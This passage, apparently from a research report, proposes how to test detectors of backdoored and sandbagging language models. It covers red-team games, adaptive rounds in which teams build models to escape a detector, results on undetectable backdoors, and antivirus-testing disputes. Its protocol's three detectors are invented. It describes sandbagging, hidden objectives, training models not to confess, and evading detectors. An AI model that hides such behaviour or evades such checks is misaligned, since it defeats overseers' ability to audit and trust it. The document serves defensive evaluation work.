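The teams first played a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team's methods mostly worked in 40 person-hours, though they missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the real game, the blue team had four times as long but classified only one of five models correctly. The only model it reported as fit for release was a sandbagger.

After the blue team got permission to train the models, it scored two out of five, but one of the two correct answers was close to a guess. The team gave one benign model and one sandbagger each a 49% probability of sandbagging, which counted as right for the benign model and wrong for the sandbagger. It had identified that sandbagger correctly in the first phase. If the team had given the benign model 51%, it would have scored one out of five.

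The contrast with the trial suggests that a determined opponent makes a large difference, but the models and some of the methods also changed. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. They add that the red team trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might, and that such models may be harder to catch than ones that start sandbagging by accident.

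The game also didn't test a fixed detector. The red team had to guess what the blue team would try, and the blue team could change its approach as it went along. Testers have to keep a particular detector unchanged to measure how much performance it loses against an informed opponent.

### An adaptive round

An adaptive round would combine the frozen product of a retrospective test with a red team:

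1. The developer hands over the detector with its threshold and settings fixed.
2. An independent red team that knows nothing about the detector builds a first set of models, for example 20 with hidden behaviours and 20 clean ones.
3. The testers tell the red team how the detector works. If the public can get the detector, they also give the team a copy.
4. The red team builds a second set of the same size, under the same budget.
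5. The testers check that the hidden behaviours work and that all the models are still competent, then run the unchanged detector on both sets.
6. They publish the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each set.

The same team should build both sets of models, because models can be harder to audit for reasons unrelated to the detector. Sheshadri and colleagues weren't trying to defeat any particular tool when they trained their AuditBench models not to confess, yet the choice of training method greatly changed how often the auditing agent succeeded. If different teams built the two sets, testers couldn't separate the effect of knowing the detector from differences in technique. The red team will also improve with practice. To measure that, testers would need another team that builds two sets and learns nothing about the detector in between, which may cost too much.

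The budget should cover staff hours, computing time, the number of times the team may run the detector, and the number of failed models it may discard. The testers also have to set minimum standards for the models. Otherwise the team could evade the detector with a backdoor that hardly ever works. The testers might require the behaviour to appear on 90% of triggered prompts, and allow a loss of no more than five points on ordinary tasks, as Taylor and colleagues did for benign models.

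The red team should be free to design clean models that provoke false alarms, provided the models are harmless. An attacker could use such models to make people stop trusting a detector. Twenty clean models are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low, but enough to reveal a large increase.

Suppose a detector catches 18 of the 20 models in the first set and 6 of the 20 in the second. If the models are independent, the 95% intervals are 68% to 99% and 12% to 54%, so the drop is clearly real. But if the detector missed all 14 models in the second set for the same reason, the team has found one weakness, which the developer may be able to fix. Testers should report how many distinct weaknesses the team found, and can give the details to the developer without publishing them. If the developer repairs the detector, testers need to run a new round with new models.

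A large drop in the detection rate proves that somebody with that budget can beat the detector. If the rate stays high, the test shows only that one team failed, and a better team might have succeeded. Testers can make a high rate more convincing by using a second red team or a larger budget.

When a test includes several detectors, testers should build a separate set of models to evade each one, with the same budget for each set. They should then run every detector on every set. If one detector catches the models built to evade another, a buyer has a good reason to use both.

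Antivirus testers disagreed about whether to create new malware, but an adaptive round requires creating new models. The red team should keep these models private, and can often give them a harmless behaviour, such as printing a fixed phrase, in place of a bad one.

### Proven limits

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen showed that no program can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not a virus. The proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory and a detector that always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Antivirus products make mistakes, so the theorem doesn't rule out a product that catches 99% of malware.

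Cohen's result also doesn't strictly apply to a language model on its own, because a model accepts inputs of limited length. In principle a tester could try them all, though in practice there are far too many. An agent that can run programs and store data without limit is closer to Cohen's setting.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an adversary can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model. ("Efficient" means, roughly, that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows.) For two simple types of two-layer network, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar notes that later work extended such results to pretrained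 image networks and, for one class of deep networks, to testers with unlimited computing power.

All these results on hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights assume that the adversary constructs the weights, but many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this difference is crucial, because a model can learn a backdoor from examples only if the trigger is learnable, and then a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. Khilar's successes fit that argument but are far from proving it. The argument also doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the company that trained the model, since that company could have constructed the weights.

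Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked when defence is possible, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their game, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on a trigger but almost the same everywhere else. The defender gets the function and one input, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. The defender is therefore a monitor rather than a detector of backdoored models. The attacker's method has to work for a trigger chosen at random. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

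max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the changed function may differ from the original. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how varied the functions in the class F are, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A small ε helps the defender because the function's behaviour on other inputs is then a better guide to what it should have done on this one. If VC(F) is 1,000, the defender is almost always right when ε is one in a million, but may do no better than a coin toss when ε is one in a thousand. A language model has billions of weights and probably a VC dimension at least as large, so the formula guarantees a defence only against backdoors that change the model's behaviour on almost no ordinary inputs.

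A defender with limited computing power can still succeed if the functions are easy to learn from examples, and for some other functions, such as decision trees of moderate size. For arbitrary programs of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if certain strong cryptographic assumptions hold. These results don't establish whether an efficient defence exists for trained language models.

### Scores for a stated adversary

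The theorems rule out a detector that works against every adversary, but a buyer rarely faces all of them. A detector's score is still useful if it comes with a description of the adversary it applies to.

| Adversary | What testers can measure |
|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the detector | Detection rate on an ordinary test set |
| Knows how the detector works | Detection rate in an adaptive round with a description only |
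| Can also run the detector | Detection rate in an adaptive round with a copy |
| Can construct the weights to hide a backdoor cryptographically | No detection rate that would reassure a buyer |

Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection is obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. That seems too strong for the first row, since Microsoft's scanner caught most of the backdoored models in its test, none of which were designed to evade it. It may well be right for the last row, where a buyer has to rely on other safeguards that Reese and colleagues recommend, such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it in use.

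A company that screens hobbyists' uploads can start with the first row of the table, but it should expect some uploaders to fit later rows once they learn which detector it uses. A government that buys a model from a supplier it distrusts should ask for the adaptive results and treat even good results as incomplete.

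## Who runs the test, who pays and how disputes are settled

Somebody has to hold the secret models, give the red team a copy of the detector and rule on developers' objections to the results. In antivirus testing, commercial laboratories do most of the equivalent work and earn much of their income from the vendors they test. The best-known dispute over this arrangement was between the vendor CrowdStrike and the test laboratory NSS Labs.

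### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

In 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon product privately. It later ended the deal because it doubted the quality of the tests, which had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS then decided to include Falcon in a public comparison, and CrowdStrike refused to take part. NSS argued that any product good enough to sell is good enough to test, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*. When CrowdStrike blocked NSS from buying Falcon, NSS got it through another company.

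On 10 February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS and asked a federal court in Delaware to stop it from publishing the results. The court refused, according to The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab*. The judge did not accept that NSS had broken any contract, and reasoned that a review would not reveal trade secrets because NSS had tested Falcon from the outside. The judge also found that an order would hurt NSS more than publication would hurt CrowdStrike, which could answer a wrong result by releasing its own data.

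NSS published the results that month. Falcon scored 74.17%, while three other products from newer vendors each scored more than 99%. But CrowdStrike had disconnected Falcon from its cloud service before the test was over. NSS said that it had not counted the unfinished parts as failures, and that Falcon had already missed various attacks before the disconnection. Excluding the unfinished parts may have been fair to Falcon, but its score covered fewer attacks than a complete test, so readers could not safely compare it with the other products' scores.

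On 18 September 2018 NSS brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS accused the vendors of conspiring to boycott it and of using licence terms that kept it from buying their products for public tests. It also objected to a draft AMTSO standard under which laboratories would tell vendors in advance how they planned to test, which NSS likened to giving vendors the answers before the test.

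NSS and CrowdStrike settled all their lawsuits in May 2019, on confidential terms. NSS retracted its result and apologised, acknowledging that the test was incomplete and that Falcon had not been "properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". In August a judge dismissed NSS's antitrust claims, partly because NSS had not shown that the market was damaged or that ESET and AMTSO took part in the alleged conspiracy. Symantec had not contested the conspiracy allegation at that stage. NSS could have amended its complaint but dropped the case on 3 December. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) credited AMTSO with becoming "more fair and balanced". An AMTSO board member called the suit disruptive, expensive and without merit.

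No court ruled on whether the Falcon test was accurate or whether the vendors had organised a boycott. NSS's retraction was part of a settlement, so it is weaker evidence than a court's finding would have been.

### What advance notice gives away

If the retraction is right, the case is a good argument for advance notice, because CrowdStrike's engineers would have spotted the wrong settings at once if they had checked the configuration before the test. But CrowdStrike did know about the test, and it used that knowledge to go to court and disconnect the product. Advance notice can therefore also help a vendor that wants to prevent any result.

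Whether advance notice reveals the answers to a test depends on what the laboratory includes in it. A vendor that knows which files the test will use can add them to its database in a day, but one that knows only that the test will involve ransomware on Windows 11 can do little except improve its protection against ransomware, which its customers would welcome. Even routine details can help a dishonest vendor, as Tencent's list of the programs in AV-TEST's speed tests showed.

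Testers of model detectors can give notice of a test more safely than antivirus testers can, because a developer who has handed over a detector in a sealed container can't change it afterwards, whereas an antivirus product keeps updating itself during a test. A trial run on public models, like the one NIST offered, would let the developer check the settings first. The developer could still prepare for whatever the notice describes, so the notice should name the broad kinds of hidden behaviour but not the makers of the models or their training methods.

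### What AMTSO's standard requires

AMTSO's first principles, published in 2008, came out of discussions among more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists, according to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*. They were too general to settle a dispute like the one over Falcon. In May 2017, three months after NSS published its results, AMTSO's members approved a draft standard. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) reports that several recent controversies over published tests prompted the draft. The first final version followed a year later (AMTSO, 2018).

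Version 1.2, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), sets out this procedure:

1. The tester notifies vendors between two months and five business days before the test starts. Posting the notice on AMTSO's website is enough, even if a vendor never sees it.
2. The tester supplies a plan that covers the purpose, dates, methods, product settings, scoring and origin of the samples.
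3. Any vendor whose product is in the test may become a "participant" at no extra charge. Participants must disclose features that interfere with testing, and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. In return, they may check their product's configuration and publish comments on the test.
4. The tester publishes the results along with the source of the funding, any conflicts of interest and any other services that vendors could have bought from it.
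5. AMTSO checks whether the tester followed the standard and posts the plan, the comments and its verdict on a public page.

The disclosures required of participants would cover what Qihoo and Tencent did, but a vendor with something to hide can decline to become a participant.

The standard leaves the most important choices to the tester, including the samples and the scoring. A vendor can ask to stay out of a test, but the tester can include its product anyway. The tester also decides whether vendors can dispute results, and may allow this only for clients who pay for consultancy. Suppose two products each miss 20 of 1,000 samples, and 5 of each product's misses are invalid samples that the other product flagged. If only one vendor is a paying client, it can have its 5 invalid misses removed and end up with 15, while its equally good competitor still has 20. The tester has to disclose the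 unequal access next to the scores, but the disclosure doesn't show readers how much difference it made.

AMTSO states that the standard does not assure the accuracy of test results. A favourable AMTSO verdict is therefore evidence that a laboratory was open about its test, but not that its results are right.

Laboratories have since moved to version 1.3. The plan in SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) was written for that version. It ends with signed promises, much like the earlier requirements, to give public notice, treat all products equally, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.

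Others besides NSS suspected that AMTSO served its vendors, and the makeup of the group that wrote version 1.2 partly supports them. Ten of its 15 members came from vendors, including CrowdStrike and Symantec, which NSS had sued, and only two came from test laboratories. However, an NSS employee had worked on earlier versions. AMTSO replies that nobody can abuse its power because both testers and vendors sit on its board. That answer is weak by itself, since a mixed board can still have a vendor majority.

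The balance between testers and vendors at AMTSO seems to have improved. AMTSO (2026) lists Stefan Dumitrascu, who works for the testing company Artifact Security, as its president and chief executive. Seven of the 14 contributors to its new guidelines on AI agents work for testing companies, and six for vendors.

### How laboratories earn their money

A laboratory can earn money by charging vendors to enter a test, running tests that a vendor commissions, testing products privately, or selling advice. It can also pay for a public test itself and then sell vendors the right to advertise their results, as SecureIQLab does.

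Each source of income creates a conflict of interest. A vendor with a poor result won't pay to advertise it, so a laboratory that sells marketing rights earns more when more products do well. Fixing the pass mark before the test reduces the temptation to be lenient, but the laboratory would still profit from an easy pass mark. If a test has an entry fee, vendors who expect to fail can decline to pay it. A laboratory that sells private tests depends on companies that it also ranks in public. CrowdStrike called NSS a "pay-to-play" business. NSS charged nothing for entry to its public tests, but the accusation has some basis because CrowdStrike had been paying NSS for private ones.

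In its 2019 comparison, NSS withheld the names of products with low scores, a policy its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". This gave vendors less reason to sue, but buyers could no longer learn from the report which products to avoid.

Vendors can also control testing through licence terms that forbid it, making exceptions only for the laboratories they like. AMTSO's participants promise not to interfere with products that a tester has legally obtained, but other vendors make no such promise. SecureIQLab accepts a request to opt out only if the product is outside the scope of the test or not yet generally available, or if publishing the result would not serve the public interest. The public-interest ground is vague enough to abuse, but SecureIQLab lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published", so readers at least learn that a result exists.

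SecureIQLab gives vendors two weeks to dispute a result and applies any change in scoring to every product. It also promises not to modify results after the final report. That promise protects the laboratory from endless lobbying, but it is too strict, because a wrong score is worth correcting even years later. NSS took more than two years to retract the Falcon result.

### Who could test model detectors

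TrojAI, which IARPA paid for, was the main exception to makers testing their own detectors. Staff from NIST and three research laboratories evaluated detectors that other teams had built. In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team or a certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. Such a body would need to know which detectors work.

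The antivirus industry has begun to test AI products, but so far mostly tools that protect a model in use. SecureIQLab's plan covers monitors that filter prompts and answers, and excludes training and fine-tuning systems. The June 2026 draft of *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (Corrons, Miller and colleagues, 2026) was AMTSO's first guidance on products that protect AI agents. It excludes model backdoors unless the test involves an agent's behaviour. AMTSO adopted the guidelines on 2 September, according to its *Documents*.

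On the same day, AMTSO adopted a change to the *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* that comes closer to testing detectors. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a security product runs a suspicious file and records what it does. Miller, Hund and colleagues (2026) added a criterion for sandboxes that can take a language model as the sample, run a set of prompts on it and report its behaviour. They left the choice of prompts and the criterion's weight to AMTSO's working group on AI.

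The framework grades features on a scale from 0 ("not available") to 10 ("exceptional capability"), and a set of test samples is optional. A sandbox could therefore get a high grade for running prompts smoothly without ever detecting a backdoored model. A fixed set of prompts would also miss any backdoor whose trigger is not among them. AMTSO's working group would have to add both clean models and models with known hidden behaviour to make the criterion a test of detection.

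Other organisations could also host the test. An international network of public AI institutes has produced guidance on automated testing of language models, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in July 2026 as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*. The UK's institute has already run the sandbagging game. Among developers, the obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It already issues joint advice, such as *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

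| Host | Independence | Access to unreleased models | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Earns nothing from detector makers | Depends on developers' consent or a legal power | Public budget, which may end with the programme |
| Consortium of developers | Members may have detectors in the test | Best, if members agree to share | Members can easily afford it |
| Paid laboratory | Depends on customers it ranks | Only under contract with a developer | Few detectors are on sale, so few customers |

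TrojAI shows both the strength and the weakness of having a public body run the test. Its testers had no reason to favour any team. But they could start work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, three years into the programme. Reese and colleagues also write that they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

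A consortium of developers could supply unreleased models, and perhaps the training records needed to support the claim that a model is clean. However, Microsoft and Anthropic would then be helping to run a test of their own detectors. Developers who agreed to recognise only their consortium's test would also risk a lawsuit like the one NSS brought against antivirus vendors, although NSS failed to show that those vendors had harmed the market.

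Paid laboratories have the most experience running tests on a schedule and answering complaints, but cost is a problem. A useful test needs hundreds of clean models, and many detectors are free research programs whose developers have no marketing budget to pay for it.

A public body with a budget for several rounds therefore seems the best host for the main comparison. Developers could contribute to a common fund without having a say in how the testers spend it. They could also lend unreleased models by letting the testers run the sealed detectors on the developers' machines. The testers should report those results separately, because a developer chooses which models to lend. Between rounds, paid laboratories could retest new versions of detectors using the public body's models and rules.

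Whoever runs the test should give every developer the same right to dispute results, free of charge. If a developer's licence forbids testing, or the developer blocks the testers' account, the report should list the detector as "refused".

Disputes over secret models are harder to settle than disputes in antivirus testing, where a laboratory can send the vendor the file its product missed. AMTSO advises testers to use only samples that vendors can check for themselves or get adequate evidence about. But a tester who hands over a secret model can't use it again. An outside reviewer with no detector in the test could examine the disputed model and tell the detector's developer only whether the label was right. When the testers retire the model, they should give it to the developer, who could then reopen the dispute. If the label turns out to be wrong, the testers should correct the published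 scores of every detector that examined the model, however old the report is.

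## A worked protocol for comparing detectors

This protocol combines the rules from the preceding sections into a single test. It is a proposal that nobody has run, and its three example detectors and their results are imaginary.

1. The testers publish the question and the access class. In this example, a company wants to screen chat models of eight billion parameters that strangers have fine-tuned from a known original. Each detector gets the suspect's files, the original model and up to four hours on one graphics processor per model. A ranking holds only for the access and budget that the detectors had.
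2. Each developer tries its detector on public models, then hands it over as a sealed program with a fixed threshold, so that nobody can adjust it to the test models. If the program breaks down during the test, the testers contact the developer before they record a failure. AMTSO requires the same of antivirus testers when, for example, a product's detection falls from 90% to 0% within a month.
3. Six independent makers build 120 models with hidden behaviour, in 30 groups of four, so that a detector can't win by recognising one maker's habits.
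4. The testers assemble 300 clean models, because a detector that flags everything would otherwise come first.
5. The testers keep these 420 models secret and set aside a smaller holdout set. Developers may submit two revised versions during the year, and each score tells them a little about the main set.
6. A red team builds further models to escape each detector, as a real attacker might.
7. The testers find the threshold at which each detector flags 1% of a separate set of clean models, and count the hidden behaviours it catches at that threshold. A detection rate means little until buyers know how many false alarms come with it.
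8. Developers have four weeks to object, free of charge, and an outside reviewer examines the disputed models, since some labels will be wrong. The testers keep all logs until they have settled the last dispute.
9. The testers publish the score of every submission. After a year they retire the main set and release the models that are safe to release, so that others can check the labels.

| Set | Hidden behaviour | Clean | Purpose |
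|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 40 | 100 | Developers build their detectors |
| Calibration | 0 | 300 | Testers set the 1% thresholds |
| Main test | 120 | 300 | Testers rank the detectors |
| Holdout | 40 | 100 | Testers check for overfitting |
| Adaptive round | 80 | 80 | Red team tries to escape three detectors |

### Why 300 and 120

A detector that raises three false alarms on 300 clean models has a measured false-alarm rate of 1%, though its true rate could be as high as 2.6%. A detector that flags 5% of clean models would raise about 15 false alarms, so 300 models are enough to distinguish the two.

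The number of hidden behaviours matters more than the number of models. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 models carry as much information as 48 independent ones. Putting six models in each group would require 60 more models and raise that figure only to 51, so testers with money to spare should add groups instead. For a detector that catches half the models, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to separate a good detector from a poor one but too large to separate two close competitors.

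The 300 clean models consist of 120 counterparts (one for each model with a hidden behaviour), 120 ordinary fine-tunes from public repositories, and 60 decoys or models with odd but innocent habits. The public fine-tunes should each use a different training recipe, given Khilar's false alarms on models trained with an unusual learning rate. The calibration set has the same mix.

The counterparts are the most important of these. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests ten ways of provoking models into revealing a hidden behaviour, each on ten models with 100 answers per model. Control models without the hidden behaviour appeared to reveal it just as often as the models that had it. Without the controls, all ten methods might have looked successful. But a good detector can pass this check. Bulut gave each backdoored model three clean counterparts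 with the same random seed, and the language model that read the weights flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models without flagging any of their counterparts.

### How the makers build and check the models

The models in a group have the same kind of behaviour and training method, but different triggers or topics and different training data. Half the groups have backdoors and half have hidden objectives. Four of the six makers also supply the public examples. The other two publish nothing in advance, and their ten groups, the unfamiliar families, have kinds of behaviour that the public examples lack.

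Each maker should train some models in full and others through adapters. In Bulut's study, the language model caught none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights, but caught 41 from a comparison of the models' outputs. Smaller training choices can also affect detection. Reese and colleagues report that probes for triggered behaviour reached an average AUROC of 0.998 when the planted response came right after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 when it came at a random later point.

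A backdoored model can enter the test only if the behaviour appears on at least 90% of triggered prompts and at most 2% of others. This rule would exclude weak backdoors, which an attacker might still find useful. In one TrojAI round on large language models, four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC. When the evaluators tried these detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. Three of the 30 groups should therefore have backdoors that work on only 30% to 60% of triggered prompts, and the testers should report the results for these groups separately.

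The makers should also check what else the training changed. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose testing whether a model organism keeps its general abilities and whether its reasoning and internal activity still resemble the original's. In 80 released models that follow hidden decision rules, they found that chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original's, and the score for natural reasoning to 47%.

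Such damage can distort a comparison of detectors. Across 19 other model organisms, the success of one tool, the logit lens, had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. (The logit lens translates activity in a middle layer into likely next words.) The tool would thus look worse on a benchmark of damaged models than on healthy ones. One remedy is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

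merged weights = (1 − q) · original + q · trained

The value of q is between 0 and 1. A smaller value keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour, so makers have to repeat the behaviour check after merging.

### Three invented detectors

Redflag flags almost any model that differs much from its original. Quickscan searches the weights for traces of trigger phrases and takes two minutes per model. Longlook is an investigator agent that runs on an open-weight model inside its sealed program. It questions the suspect model, follows up on its own guesses and takes three hours.

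| | Redflag | Quickscan | Longlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate at the developer's own threshold | 98% (1st) | 78% (2nd) | 70% (3rd) |
| False-alarm rate at that threshold | 92% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 5% (3rd) | 67% (1st) | 62% (2nd) |
| Same threshold, unfamiliar families | 3% (3rd) | 20% (2nd) | 60% (1st) |
| Same threshold, models built to escape the detector | 0% (3rd) | 10% (2nd) | 45% (1st) |

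Redflag's developer could truthfully advertise the highest detection rate of the three detectors, but Redflag also flagged 276 of the 300 clean models. At the common threshold, it caught only 6 of the 120 models with hidden behaviour.

At that threshold Quickscan caught 80 models and Longlook 74. Quickscan did better in 14 of the 30 groups, Longlook did better in 10, and they tied in six. Two equally good detectors would split at least that unevenly about half the time, so the testers should give both the same overall grade.

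Quickscan did better on familiar families, and Longlook did better on unfamiliar ones. Quickscan caught 72 of the 80 models from familiar families, while Longlook caught 50. Of the 40 models from unfamiliar families, Quickscan caught only 8 and Longlook caught 24. Longlook was ahead in eight of the ten unfamiliar groups and behind in one. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

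In the adaptive round, the red team first built 20 models with hidden behaviour before it knew anything about the detectors. Quickscan caught 13 and Longlook caught 12. The team then studied both detectors and built another 20 models to escape each one. Quickscan caught 2 of the 20 built to escape it, a clear drop. Longlook caught 9 of its 20, a drop that could easily be chance. Longlook may be hard to evade, or the team may have needed more time. Longlook also caught 11 of the 20 models built to escape Quickscan.

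Later in the year, Quickscan's developer submits a revised version that catches 95 of the 120 models in the main set. On the holdout set it catches 25 of 40, while the original version caught 26. Most of the improvement was probably overfitting, so the testers publish both figures and leave the grade unchanged.

A company that adopts ten models a year should choose Longlook, which would need 30 hours of computing a year. A repository with 100,000 models would need 300,000 hours to run Longlook on all of them. It could instead run Quickscan on everything and Longlook on only the most downloaded models, but Quickscan would miss many unfamiliar backdoors in the rest.

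### What TrojAI and AuditBench already do

TrojAI, as Reese and colleagues describe it, comes closer to this protocol than Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench.

| Requirement | TrojAI | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have no detector in the test | Yes | No, same team built the tools |
| Sealed detectors | Yes | No |
| Several independent makers | One evaluation team, several institutions | One team |
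| Several training methods | Yes | Yes, four combinations |
| Clean models | About half | None |
| 300 clean models in a test | Not for large language models | No |
| Secret test set | Yes | No, all models released |
| Holdout set | Most rounds, not large language models | No |
| Adaptive adversary | Left to future research | Only training against confession |
| Ranking at a fixed false-alarm rate | No, cross-entropy, then ROC-AUC | No, one right guess among ten |
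| Models published after use | Yes | Public from the start |

TrojAI's gaps are widest for large language models. If half of the 136 test models in its larger detection round were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still wrongly flag 4% of clean models overall.

### What it would cost

The five sets contain 1,160 models. The testers can download 320 of them from public repositories, which leaves 840 to build. Some attempts will fail. TrojAI made 28,235 models that it didn't use and 19,264 that it did, or about 2.5 for each one used. This ratio may overstate the attempts needed, because more than half of the unused models came from a single round and many were merely surplus. But unfamiliar behaviours are hard to plant. When Bulut tried kinds of behaviour that another language model had proposed, only 29 of 64 models learned them properly. At 2.5 attempts per model,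 the makers would train 2,100 models to get the 840.

Bulut made and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of a model with about 270 million parameters in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or 91 seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 45 minutes, and all 2,100 models would take about 1,600 hours. This estimate is probably too low, because hidden objectives like AuditBench's need more training material and a second stage that trains the model not to confess, so the table uses ten times as many hours. The staff time in the table is an assumption, as are the prices of $3 per hour of computing and $4,000 per week of staff time.

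| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models | 16,000 hours of computing | $48,000 |
| Running three detectors on the secret models | At most 12,240 hours | $37,000 |
| Six makers | 48 weeks of work | $192,000 |
| Red team of four | 32 weeks | $128,000 |
| Two people to run the test for a year | 90 weeks | $360,000 |

The total is about $765,000, and nearly nine-tenths of it pays for people. Using smaller models would therefore save little, and might favour weight analysis, which works best on them. Limiting the adaptive round would save more. With 20 detectors, the red team would need 160 weeks and $640,000 to build models against all of them, so testers should reserve that round for the best five or so. They could also save the makers some time by using AuditBench's released models as public examples for a test on larger models.

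This is too much for a single research group, but modest for a government programme or the large AI companies working together. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because nobody has published how long it takes to make a varied set of convincing model organisms.

### Secrecy and leaks

Outsiders can't check secret models, so the testers have to look for mistakes themselves before the test begins. Sheshadri and colleagues found the faulty training data in AuditBench by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted, and the testers should do the same. Two reviewers who have no detector in the test should also examine a random tenth of the models. Some mistakes will probably still go unnoticed until the testers publish the set, a year after buyers began to rely on the results.

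People who know the secret models may also tell a detector's developer about them, so each maker should know only its own 20 models in the main test. If one maker leaks its models, the other five-sixths of the test is still sound, and the favoured detector may do suspiciously well on that maker's groups.

### Keeping the models safe

Collecting hundreds of models with hidden bad behaviour in one place creates a risk that someone will steal a backdoored model and upload it under a harmless name.

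The best protection is to plant behaviour that does no damage outside the test. The backdoors in Bulut's study redirect web requests to addresses that nobody can register, and Bulut never ran the code the models wrote. Makers can replace most harmful behaviour with similar harmless substitutes. For example, a model could recommend a company that doesn't exist. Makers should vary the substitutes, because a test in which every trigger produced a fixed phrase would favour scanners that look for fixed responses.

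A model of this size takes up about 16 gigabytes, so all 840 would fit on a few encrypted disks. The testers should keep these disks offline, require two people to unlock them, and store the labels elsewhere. They should run detectors on machines without a network connection and wipe the machines after each run. If a model leaks, the testers can publish its fingerprint so that repositories can block exact copies, but anyone could get around the block by changing a single weight.

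When the testers retire the set, they should release only the models with harmless substitutes and let vetted researchers examine the rest on the testers' machines. Most methods for planting hidden behaviour are already public, so attackers learn little when testers build these models. The red team's work is more dangerous because it shows how to evade particular products, so the testers should leave it out of the public release.

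### What a pass is worth

A model may still have a hidden behaviour after a detector with a good grade has passed it. Suppose that one model in 100 has a hidden behaviour. For the behaviours in the main test, a pass from Longlook lowers the chance to about 1 in 260, and a pass from Quickscan lowers it to 1 in 300. If the attacker has studied Longlook as the red team did, the chance after a pass is about 1 in 180. If the attacker has studied Quickscan, it is 1 in 110, so the buyer has learned almost nothing from the scan.

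The testers should print these figures beside the grade, along with the access class, the date and a note that every hidden behaviour in the test was planted. The grade should expire when they retire the test set. They should not award a general label such as "certified", because developers would quote it without the conditions.
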